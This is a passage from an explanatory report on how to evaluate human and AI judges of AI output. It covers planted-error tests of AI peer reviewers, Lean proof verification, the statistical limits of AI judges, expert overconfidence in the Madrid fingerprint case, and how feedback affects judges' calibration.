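Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, built a more careful test from 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They used four types of error at three levels of severity:

| | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A cited value is slightly off | A cited paper gets credit for the wrong method | A cited conclusion is reversed |
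| Numbers | The abstract and main text differ in the second decimal | Two digits are swapped | Percentages add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | A minor term has the wrong sign | An operator is wrong | The units can't match |
| General | A typo | The methods don't fit the results | The abstract contradicts the main text |

Each paper had one clean copy and three damaged ones. A damaged copy normally contained one error of each type, and the three copies together covered all twelve combinations. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors in total.

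The three strongest of the twelve AI reviewers caught 57–73% of the subtle errors. Two small models trained for reviewing missed more than 95% of even the blatant ones. Grading errors by how obvious they are shows where a judge starts to fail, which a single hit rate can't show. A human judge who catches every blatant error but few subtle ones will probably struggle when a new generator makes less obvious mistakes. However, these grades aren't comparable across types of error, because a subtle citation error may be much harder to find than a typo.

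The researchers used the clean copies to look for false positives. For most reviewers, under 10% of the flags on these copies were clearly wrong. This percentage is a share of the flags, not a false-alarm rate. Zubeldia and colleagues checked the mathematical flags with part of Skepthical, their own AI reviewer and one of the twelve reviewers, so Skepthical's low false-positive figure should be treated with some caution.

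A "clean" copy of a paper is one to which nobody has added errors, but it may still contain errors of its own. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. Experts checked 316 of the flags and confirmed 263. If a test treats every untouched paper as flawless, the real errors a careful judge finds in them will count as false alarms.

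### Mistakes that nobody planted

The biggest weakness of planted errors is that nobody knows how they compare with the mistakes a current AI system makes on its own. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, as does Litvak: their planted errors may not resemble those that occur naturally in papers.

Estimates of how many mistakes a paper contains depend on whether planted errors are as easy to catch as natural ones. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. If 83% of those flags were right, it found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. It also caught 60% of 90 errors that the researchers had planted in copies of their own papers. If it catches natural mistakes at the same rate, the average paper contains about 6.5. If natural mistakes are harder to spot and it catches only 30%, the average paper contains about 13. We can't determine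 from the planted errors which figure is closer.

An AI system's own mistakes are likely to be harder to find than planted ones, because many systems check their work before submitting it and the mistakes that remain are the ones they missed. Suppose a draft contains 80 easy mistakes, of which a judge catches 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which the judge catches 30%. The judge catches 78% overall. The system then removes 90% of the easy mistakes and 20% of the hard ones, leaving 8 easy and 16 hard. The same judge now catches only half. A test maker who plants errors in the original proportions will still report 78%.

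Test items have to come from current generators. Planting an error in a current system's report produces a test item with the right style and length, but it doesn't reproduce the mistakes that survive the system's own checks. To collect such mistakes, an evaluator can give the system tasks whose answers somebody can verify independently, such as calculations or programs with thorough tests, and save the failures.

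As another remedy, Litvak suggests estimating how common each kind of natural error is and weighting the planted ones to match. If reviewers find five natural errors of some kind and normally catch 10% of that kind, there are probably about fifty. Litvak points out that this doesn't work for errors no reviewer can catch. It also relies on planted errors to measure the 10%.

### Waiting to see what happens

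Sometimes the right answer becomes known later. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and by mid-November three had been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians. An evaluator could show those three papers to referees who hadn't heard about the retractions. The mistakes in them were made by a current system rather than planted by the evaluator.

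But three papers are a very small test, and the other 719 could contain errors even though they haven't been retracted. Later outcomes reveal only the errors that somebody notices, which are likely to be the easier ones to find. Some errors also take so long to surface that an AI system would be obsolete by then. Zeilberger (2026) reported that a faulty step had turned up in the proof of a lemma in his own 2018 paper, which referees had passed.

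Some flaws never lead to a bad outcome. Zeilberger's lemma was true and its proof was easy to fix, so anyone who relied on the lemma would have been fine.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

The error came to light because an AI system had rewritten the paper in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person may skim a step because the conclusion looks right, as Zeilberger thinks his referees did, but Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the rules.

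Until recently, checking proofs in Lean took too much work for ordinary papers. Now any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own results, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Taylor's paper was part of Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research that contained 27,939 papers on 5 December, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026). An evaluator could therefore take papers that referees had already judged, have their proofs checked in Lean, and count how many of the faulty steps the referees had caught. The answers wouldn't depend on the referees or the evaluator, whichever of them knew more.

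A Lean check proves exactly the statement written in the code, which may not be the one in the paper. Xena gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A person who knows Lean would spot this at once, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions that a human expert has to read. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but an evaluator who treated "has Lean code" as "correct" would have had the wrong answer key for about one in eight.

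Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how to check an answer when the system may outdo the judge. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of the hypothesis sixteen months earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had vetted the statement and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.

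The checking software can also contain mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of bugs that people found in Lean's own checker and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. The remedy is to run several checkers written by different people, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did for the Riemann hypothesis. Two of those checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

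Tao (2026) warns in *Palomar* that somebody also has to look for added assumptions. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Some proofs in *Formal Papers*, by contrast, assume well-known theorems that nobody has yet added to its library. Radar Digital notes that the project records these assumptions, so an evaluator can leave those papers out.

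A theorem can pass a perfect check of the right statement even though a referee was right to object to a step in the original proof, because an AI system may repair the bad step while translating it. The answer key therefore has to include the repairs as well as the final result.

A mismatch between a paper and its Lean version doesn't prove the paper wrong, because the AI system may have mistranslated the result or missed an assumption that specialists take for granted. In *Formal Papers*, 1,109 records have a label meaning that a key result is false, according to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report, but the project warns that such mismatches are not necessarily errors in the papers. If an evaluator used these labels unchecked, referees who had correctly accepted a paper would seem to have missed an error.

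Referees also decide whether a result is new, important and clearly explained, and Lean can't score any of that. Outside mathematics and some kinds of software, there is usually no formal statement to prove.

### More time or more people

For most professional work, the best available answer comes from people with more time and better information than the judge. Their review is most trustworthy when the extra time or information settles the question, for example when they rerun an analysis or read a cited paper and find that it contradicts the claim.

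Judges may not use those resources unless they are required to. Zubeldia and colleagues let the coding agent Claude Code download cited papers, but it never did, and it caught at most 27% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers. The Skepthical system, which had to read the cited papers, caught 47%. Skepthical also used models from three companies, which may explain some of the difference, and it had no such lead on the machine-learning papers, probably because the models already knew that literature. People may not look things up either, so an evaluator should require the reviewers who write an answer key to record what they opened and ran.

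In Bianchi and colleagues' study, the researchers themselves served as the experts, and they reviewed only the passages that the checker had flagged. Their verdicts are a reasonable guide to how many of its flags were right, but not to what it missed. They also saw the checker's explanations before judging, much as firearms verifiers often see the first examiner's conclusion. People writing an answer key should read the work before they see anyone else's verdict.

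Expert consensus is the right standard when the question is what a profession accepts, such as how much detail particle physicists should publish. It is much weaker for questions of fact. In the firearms test, most examiners failed to eliminate the suspect's gun, and consensus scoring accepted their answers. Consensus is weakest where an AI system outdoes the experts, because colleagues who don't understand the system's answer may outvote the one person who does.

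### Replacing items without losing the scale

Test items become less useful as people share the answers and generators improve. Litvak published all 100 errors and accepts that this ruins them as a test, but expects that anyone can repeat the exercise with ten new papers. Zubeldia and colleagues chose papers posted after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have seen them. An evaluator using human judges would need to ask them whether they had already read the paper.

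Tests built the same way can differ in difficulty. Given identical instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% in the machine-learning papers, although the error types and severity levels were the same. For citation errors, it caught 18% in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning. A different AI model planted the errors in each field, which may have contributed to the gap. If the astrophysics papers had been used for one test and the machine-learning papers for a later one, the reviewer would have seemed to improve by 20 percentage points without changing.

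The usual way to tell whether the judges have changed or the flaws have become harder to see is to keep some old items in each new test. Suppose judges caught 80% of the flaws in March. In June, they catch 80% of the flaws in the items kept from March but 55% of those in items from a new generator. The judges haven't changed, so the new flaws are harder to see.

If the judges catch only 70% of the old flaws in June, they have changed too. On the *z* scale from signal detection, a fall from 80% to 70% is a drop of 0.32. Adding that to the *z* value for 55% gives 0.44, or 67%. The March judges would probably have caught about 67% of the new flaws, so 13 of the 25 points between 80% and 55% come from harder items and 12 from the change in the judges. This assumes that the judges' performance changed equally on old and new flaws, which may not be true if they are just out of practice with the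 old kind.

The test also needs sound items from both dates, to distinguish a loss of skill from greater leniency. Because judges may remember old items, an evaluator can split the March items into two halves of similar difficulty, give each half to a different group of judges, and swap the halves in June.

### Could a stronger AI judge supply the answers?

A stronger AI model could mark thousands of items overnight, but its verdicts contain mistakes of their own. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much such a judge can help. In their setting, an evaluator wants to know how often a new model is right and has a few certified answers and an unlimited supply of verdicts from an AI judge. The evaluator can correct the judge's bias using the items that have both:

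estimated score = average verdict on the many items + average of (right answer − verdict) on the few

(A right answer from the model counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and so do the judge's verdicts.) The correction makes the estimate right on average, but it still needs enough certified answers to be precise. Dorner and colleagues proved that, however many verdicts the judge supplies, no unbiased method of this kind can make the certified answers worth more than this many times their number:

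1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers, *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5, so the AI verdicts can at most double the effective number of certified answers. With 500 certified answers and a million AI verdicts, the evaluator can do no better than with 1,000 certified answers alone.

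Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and 900 of the judge's verdicts are right. If the judge flags as wrong 50 of the 100 wrong answers and 50 right ones, each certified answer is worth only about 1.25 used without the judge. If it flags all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, the figure is 1.8. In experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, this figure stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

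Certified answers are needed even when the judge is usually right. Suppose an AI judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 95, because it agrees with the judge on the 80 and also shares 15 of its mistakes. B is more accurate but scores only 85, because it shares only 5 of the judge's mistakes.

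The same mathematics applies when the evaluator tests a human judge using an AI model's verdicts as the answer key. If the model is no more accurate than the person, it can at most halve the number of certified answers needed. A more accurate model can save more. One that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the person could at best cut the number to an eighth, though the saving would usually be smaller. But the evaluator needs certified answers to find out how accurate the model is, and has to check again for each new generator.

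Dorner and colleagues' limit of two doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. Both planted-error studies took advantage of this by using AI models to decide whether a reviewer's comment matched a planted error. The models were shown the error, so they didn't have to find it. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, three models from different companies all agreed on 93.5% of these decisions in the first round. However, the researchers compared the results with a person's for only one paper, and Litvak's AI agent at first used matching methods that were too crude. An evaluator who uses AI models to mark human judges' comments should therefore have people mark a random sample of the same comments.

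## Does experts' confidence outlast their competence?

Certified answers are expensive, so an evaluator may prefer to ask judges how sure they are and check only the verdicts they doubt. That saves money safely only if judges become less sure as they become less accurate. The argument that they won't runs like this:

1. Judges become confident by being right, or by thinking they were.
2. Only feedback about mistakes makes them less confident.
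3. People who judge AI output rarely learn that they made a mistake.
4. The generator changes, and its new mistakes are harder for them to see.
5. So their accuracy falls while their confidence stays the same.

The conclusion follows if every premise holds without exception, but a new generator's output isn't always harder to judge. Guo and colleagues found that untrained people spotted faces generated by GPT-5 more easily than those generated by StyleGAN2. The claims about confidence and feedback take more work to check.

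### When experience makes people accurate

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation has to contain signs that reliably go with the right answer, and the expert has to have had enough opportunity to learn them. The two had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often right.

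Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the signs they used, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. Share traders have much less to learn from, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

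Text from an AI generator contains reliable signs of its origin as long as the generator stays the same. Names such as Emily and Sarah helped one of Russell and colleagues' readers spot articles by GPT-4o and Claude. But that cue is specific to those models and may be useless with the next one. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of many professions that found that experts did better when the things they judged didn't change.

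They also think that most experts are good at some parts of their job and poor at others. An auditor may judge unpaid invoices well but be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Experts can move from a task they do well to one they do poorly without noticing, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. For the same reason, someone who is skilled at judging one AI system may feel just as skilled at judging its successor.

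But Kahneman and Klein also give a reason to doubt that confidence comes mainly from past success. People are often confident because the information in front of them fits together, even when it is sparse and poor. An AI system's report might repeat the same wrong figure in its summary, table and conclusion, and a judge could find this consistency reassuring on the first day in the job. The judge's confidence would not be left over from earlier competence, because it never depended on competence.

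Feedback doesn't always reduce confidence. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman tested and interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew who would do well. Statistics from the officer school showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as sure about each new candidate, and later called this the "illusion of validity". Telling judges of AI systems only their overall error rate may likewise leave them just as confident in each judgment.

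Some feedback makes people confident in a mistake. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made the hunches come true. Consensus scoring could similarly mislead raters when most of them miss the same flaw.

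*Confidence judgments are associated with face identification accuracy* (Jeckeln, Mamassian and O'Toole, 2022) cites research in which hints of agreement from the person running a police lineup made witnesses more confident afterwards. A witness's confidence is a better guide to accuracy if police record it immediately after the identification.

### What forensic examiners believe about their errors

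*Surveying practicing firearm examiners* (Scurich, Garrett and Thompson, 2022) describes an earlier survey of 183 forensic examiners by Murrie and colleagues. Some examiners said a false positive was impossible, while others thought one happened half the time in pattern evidence, which covers fingerprints, firearms and documents. When asked where their estimates came from, 79% could not cite a source, and only 12 people named a specific article or study.

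Scurich and colleagues surveyed 79 firearms examiners and asked them to estimate their profession's false-positive rate. About a third skipped the question. The rest estimated between 0.01% and 10%, most often 1%, and examiners with a professional certificate gave much the same estimates as those without one. When asked what affected their work, one examiner wrote that nothing affected its quality.

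These surveys don't prove that examiners are overconfident. The typical answer of 1% is close to the rates that Monson and colleagues measured in their black-box study, and people can be right about a number without remembering where they read it. But if an examiner's estimate never came from data, new data are unlikely to change it.

Surveys suggest that examiners seldom hear about their mistakes. Scurich and colleagues asked examiners how often a verifier disagreed with them, and 72% said "rarely" and 22% said "never". A verifier who already knows the first examiner's conclusion is a weak check, but the first examiner may still take agreement as proof of being right. In the FBI's 2011 study, most fingerprint examiners wrongly excluded at least one print, yet most knew of no such mistake they had made since their training.

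There is less evidence about people who judge AI output. Arena shows its voters which models they compared, but it doesn't tell them whether their preferred answer was correct. Russell and colleagues' readers never learned which articles they had misjudged. Some judges do discover their mistakes, such as a programmer who accepts faulty code and then has to fix it. Nobody seems to have measured how often paid raters or expert graders learn of a mistake, so the premise that they rarely do is plausible but not established.

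### The Madrid fingerprint

The FBI's fingerprint error of 2004 is the best-documented case of experts who stayed certain when they were wrong. That March, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators near the scene and sent the FBI a digital image. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven features of the print and used them to search databases of fingerprints from more than 47 million people. The search returned a list of 20 candidates, and Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth.

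On 19 March the laboratory identified the print as Mayfield's. A second examiner verified the match and the head of the unit agreed. On 13 April the Spanish police sent a report that described the result as "negativo". Two days later the laboratory told the FBI's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident", although it hadn't asked the Spanish police for their reasons. The head of the unit flew to Madrid the following week to explain the FBI's position, and didn't expect the Spanish police to present theirs.

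The FBI arrested Mayfield in May. He spent 14 days in custody before the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification, according to *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), a report by the Justice Department's inspector general.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* reconstructs how the examiners reached the wrong answer. Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints were alike. Green had charted 15 features that the crime-scene print seemed to share with Mayfield's, and ten of them appeared in roughly the same places on Daoud's finger. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger, and Green had apparently read them into blurred areas after seeing Mayfield's print. He also reinterpreted five of the seven features he had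 marked for the search so that they fitted Mayfield's print better, although he had marked four of those five correctly the first time.

Misplaced confidence partly explains why examiners wrongly matched the print to Mayfield. Kenneth Moses, an independent expert appointed by the court, also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. He said later that he had never seen or read of prints from two different people that shared eight of the features examiners compare. That experience would have been a reasonable guide when detectives supplied the suspects, but a computer search picks out the people whose prints look most similar, including innocent people.

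Suppose only one person in ten million has a fingerprint similar enough to fool an expert. A suspect detectives found by other means will almost never be such a person, but a database of 47 million people will contain about five. An expert can compare prints as skilfully as before and still be wrong more often, because the same degree of similarity is weaker evidence when the suspect comes from a database search.

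Ken Smith, an examiner who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistakes, told the Inspector General's staff about 25 to 30 wrong identifications. All but one involved a candidate from a computer search. (This isn't an error rate, because it doesn't show how many correct identifications came from searches.)

The laboratory also had little experience of being wrong. The unit had made thousands of identifications since its head took the post in 2001, and he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. The Inspector General thought this might be because the first examiners worked carefully or because verification caught very little. He blamed the laboratory's reaction to the Spanish report on overconfidence in its examiners' skill.

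In other ways the case doesn't fit the argument. The examiners got feedback within four weeks of their mistake, before anybody was arrested, and they discounted it. There is also no evidence that their skill had declined. The FBI had been using this search system since 1999, and the Inspector General's consultants pointed to many differences between the prints that should have stopped the examiners from declaring a match. The FBI explained away the most obvious one, in the upper left of the print, by supposing it came from a second touch.

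The laboratory didn't know Mayfield's religion when it first declared a match, but by the time the Spanish police objected, the examiners knew that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. The head of the unit admitted that the examiners might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been somebody like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. The Inspector General concluded that this information had probably made the examiners less willing to reconsider, though it was not the main cause.

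Mayfield's case shows that experts can remain confident in a mistaken judgment even after it is directly challenged. It can't show how often that happens, because investigators studied this match only after it had gone badly wrong.

### Surer people are often more accurate

Studies of faces suggest that the more confident members of a group are usually more accurate than the rest. If so, confidence has some connection to current competence.

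In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 57 professional face examiners and 13 super-recognizers, people with an unusual natural talent for recognising faces. Participants had up to three months to compare 20 pairs of photographs with whatever tools they liked. They rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The researchers measured confidence as the rating's distance from zero.

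In both groups, people who were more confident on average also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation, Kendall's *τ*, was 0.29 for examiners and 0.54 for super-recognizers. Ignoring ties, this means the more confident of two randomly chosen examiners would be the more accurate one about 65% of the time. For super-recognizers the figure would be 77%, but it is very uncertain because there were only 13 of them.

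Part of this relationship may arise because Hahn and colleagues calculated confidence and accuracy from the same ratings. Someone who answered 0 for many pairs would get a low confidence score and also lose accuracy, because a 0 doesn't separate matching pairs from non-matching ones.

Jeckeln and colleagues avoided this problem by not using a rating scale. Their 54 student participants saw three photographs of faces and picked the one that showed a different person from the other two. After doing this twice, they said which of their two answers was more likely to be right. Confidence was correlated with accuracy here too, so people can have some sense of which of their answers to trust.

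The portrait experiment of 2025–26 found a similar pattern among 1,664 members of the public. Participants judged 20 portraits, then rated their ability to detect AI images before seeing their scores. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* reports that this rating correlated with accuracy at 0.41 among people on phones and 0.27 among people on computers. Older participants were less accurate on average, but also less confident. Among phone users, confidence still predicted accuracy after the researchers allowed for age, sex and how often people came across AI images.

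These participants had seen the right answers for only four practice images, which counts against the premise that only feedback can keep confidence in line with accuracy. People can also tell when a case feels hard, and the face examiners were much less confident about pairs they rated as difficult.

But confidence is a poor way to compare different kinds of judges. The test that Hahn and colleagues analysed also included fingerprint examiners and students. In the original results, which Jeckeln and colleagues discuss, face examiners avoided the high-confidence answers at the ends of the scale. Fingerprint examiners were about as cautious but less accurate. Students were far less accurate than face examiners but didn't avoid high-confidence answers. Selecting evaluators by confidence would therefore have favoured some students over the professionals.

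### A correct ranking in which everyone is overconfident

A correlation shows whether surer people are more accurate than less sure people. It doesn't show whether anybody is as accurate as they think. Here are three invented judges whose confidence doesn't change when a new generator arrives:

| | Average confidence | Right, old generator | Right, new generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 95% | 93% | 75% |
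| Judge B | 90% | 88% | 70% |
| Judge C | 85% | 83% | 65% |

With both generators, ranking the three judges by confidence also ranks them by accuracy, so an evaluator choosing one should pick A at either date. But each judge's overconfidence rose from 2 points with the old generator to 20 with the new one. A study that reported only the correlation between confidence and accuracy would show no change. The results for face examiners and portraits are therefore compatible with confidence staying the same while accuracy falls.

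To detect the change, an evaluator needs judges to state their confidence as a percentage for each verdict, and then needs to know which verdicts were right. The *Brier score* combines the two:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)²

The result is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, so a lower score is better. Suppose judge B is always exactly 90% sure. With the old generator, B is right 88% of the time:

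0.88 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.12 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.106

With the new generator, B is right 70% of the time:

0.70 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.30 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

A judge who says "fifty-fifty" every time also scores 0.25, however often they are right. B still has skill, but anyone who took B's stated confidence at face value would do no better on this measure than if they relied on that judge.

If B admitted to being only 70% sure, the score would be 0.21. So about 0.104 of the total rise of 0.144 comes from B being wrong more often, and 0.04 comes from overstated confidence. Reporting confidence honestly would remove only the 0.04, but it would still help because B's employer would know to check more of the work.

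B could do better still by knowing which verdicts were doubtful. Suppose B is right 90% of the time on half the items and 50% of the time on the other half, which again averages 70%. If B can tell the two halves apart and reports 90% confidence on one and 50% on the other, the score falls to 0.17. The employer could then find five sixths of B's mistakes by checking only the doubtful half.

### What "calibration" means in the August 2026 comparison

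In a paper from August 2026, Kim and colleagues reanalysed the portrait data and gave 198 of the same portraits to 19 AI models that can read images. According to the paper's title, the best models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI portraits, "but not their calibration". At first, this seems to show that people's confidence is already accurate.

Here "calibration" means that people don't lean towards one answer. It has nothing to do with how sure they are. The researchers measured the lean with the criterion *c* from signal detection theory:

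*c* = −[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] / 2

A judge has a *c* of zero if the share of fakes they miss equals the share of real photographs they wrongly flag. A positive *c* means the judge leans towards "real", and a negative one means they lean towards "AI". People's average *c* was close to zero in every age group, including people in their sixties, who misjudged a third of the portraits. So being "calibrated" in this sense doesn't mean being accurate.

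Some of the models were better calibrated in the usual sense:

| | Right overall | *d'* | *c* | Average confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in their twenties | 88.5% | 2.33 | about 0 | not measured | not measured |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 3.13 | +0.44 | +0.1 points | 0.073 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 | −5.7 points | 0.070 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 1.1 | +1.45 | +29 points | 0.437 |

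GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, although it was biased towards answering "real". Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 fakes but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs AI-made. Its average confidence was slightly below its accuracy, and was 9.3 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick labelled nearly every image real, with very high confidence.

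The human entries for confidence have to stay empty because each person gave a single rating for the whole task, from 1 ("very not confident") to 5 ("very confident"). These ratings can rank people by confidence, and they correlated with accuracy at 0.38 across all participants. But a 4 out of 5 doesn't translate into a percentage, so we can't tell whether it was too high.

The claim that people are better balanced than the models needs some care, because the human figure averages hundreds of people, some of whom may lean strongly towards "real" and others towards "AI", whereas each model is a single judge. A *c* of zero isn't always desirable either, though it suited this test, which gave real and fake portraits equal weight. A newspaper that would rather recheck a few real photographs than print one fake might prefer a judge that leans towards "AI", as Claude Fable 5 does.

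### The study that is missing

No study seems to have followed the same experts' confidence and accuracy from one generator release to the next. The closest is Guo and colleagues' face experiment, in which participants rated their confidence and stress from 1 to 5 after each test. When 342 of them returned five months later, their gain in confidence had largely persisted, and they didn't find the task significantly more stressful.

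But these were members of the public judging the same generator as before. Their accuracy also held up, so the follow-up couldn't show whether their confidence would have fallen if their accuracy had. Kim and colleagues tested AI models in two rounds about four weeks apart, but they used only portraits from July 2025 and tested no new people.

Without such a study, it is uncertain even whether judges would be too confident or not confident enough. A judge who reads that a new model's fakes are impossible to detect might lose confidence before losing any accuracy. An evaluator who then stopped using that judge's verdicts would discard good evidence.

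## What keeps judges accurate between tests?

Between tests, an evaluator can tell judges about their mistakes, mix known-bad answers in with the real ones, have several people judge each item, or give the judges an AI assistant. Which of these is worth trying depends on whether the problem is the judge's standard, sensitivity or confidence. In the first section's example, a better generator cut a judge's accuracy by 17 points, and correcting the judge's standard recovered only two of them.

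### Telling judges about their mistakes

Even a little feedback can make people less overconfident. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (Rath, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1987 experiment in which participants answered 35 general-knowledge questions with two options each. Half of the participants were told the answers to the first five questions, on which participants had done no better than chance. They were then less overconfident on the other 30 than those who weren't told.

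Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether feedback helps people tell AI writing from human writing. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. People who saw the right answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. Both groups were about equally confident on average, but answers given with the highest confidence were usually right with feedback and right less than half the time without it.

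The people without feedback seem to have relied on false ideas about AI writing. They tended to assume a human wrote the more readable passage, and a few were wrong so consistently that they must have been following a backwards rule. Feedback gave the other group a reason to drop such rules.

Feedback may do less for people who already know what to look for. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, showed 518 people grids of Xs and Os for half a second and asked which letter was more common. Feedback after every answer reduced people's bias towards one letter and strengthened the link between how well they did and how confident they were. But their ability to tell which letter was more common (*d'*) didn't improve, even in a group that practised for seven days, and they got no better at telling their right answers from their wrong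 ones.

The two results are compatible, because people already know what an X looks like. If a new generator's flaws are visible but judges are looking for the wrong signs, feedback should improve their sensitivity. If the flaws are too faint to see, feedback may only make judges less sure of everything.

It isn't clear how long the benefits of feedback last. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) found that people who had learned how their inflation forecasts turned out remained less overconfident after the feedback stopped. Zimmermann (2019) found that good news about people's own performance had a lasting effect on their beliefs, while the effect of bad news faded. Rewarding accurate beliefs reduced this self-deception. In the visual task of *Different types of feedback change decision criterion and sensitivity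 differently*, changes in people's criterion didn't even carry over to the next day. A judge's standard may therefore need correcting repeatedly.

Much of the feedback on AI output arrives late. If a client finds a mistake in a tax memo four months after a grader approved it, the grader may not remember why it looked right, and the AI system that produced it may have changed.

Feedback can also be selective, for example when colleagues recheck only the items that a judge flags. In the first section's example, the judge missed half the flaws once the new generator arrived, but the share of flags that were correct fell only from 84% to 76%. A judge who received feedback only on flags would see that small decline and never learn about the missed flaws.

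Selective feedback isn't always harmful. In *Constructivist Coding* (2007), people who had learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse, apparently because they filled in the missing outcomes from what they knew about the task. This works only while that knowledge is accurate. A judge who wrongly assumes that a new generator makes the same mistakes as the old one will fill in the wrong outcomes.

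### Fillers that expose some mistakes at once

The *filler-control method* gives forensic examiners prompt feedback on real cases, even though nobody knows for certain whether the suspect left the print. The examiner compares the crime-scene print with the suspect's print and several *fillers*, which are prints from people known to be innocent, and isn't told which print is the suspect's. An examiner who picks a filler has made a mistake, and the laboratory can tell them so immediately. The method also stops examiners who have heard about a confession from favouring the suspect's print.

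Supporters expected the regular corrections to reduce overconfidence, and Rath and colleagues tested this on 347 students. Each student watched a short training video and judged eight crime-scene prints, four of which matched the suspect's. One group saw only the suspect's print with each crime-scene print, while the other also saw three fillers and got a message whenever they picked one.

| | Suspect's print alone | With three fillers |
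|---|---|---|
| Picked the suspect's print when it matched | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Picked the suspect's print when it didn't match | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Picked a filler when the suspect's print matched | – | 40.8% |
| Picked a filler when the suspect's print didn't match | – | 60.1% |
| Average confidence in a match minus accuracy | +0.6 points | +28 points |

Fillers made people far more overconfident. By the researchers' measure, which leaves out filler picks when the suspect's print matched, 65% of the matches were right without fillers and 34% with them. Average confidence must have been about 66% without fillers and 62% with them, which left the filler group overconfident by 28 points. Confidence hardly changed even though the task became much harder, a pattern known as the *hard-easy effect*. A second experiment with 105 forensic science students gave a similar result, and the filler group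 was again overconfident by 28 points.

The students picked fillers in about half of the sets, so they received plenty of corrections, but their confidence didn't become more accurate over the eight sets. Eight sets is very little practice, hardly any of the students had worked as examiners, and they couldn't answer "inconclusive". Working examiners might learn more from the method over months of casework.

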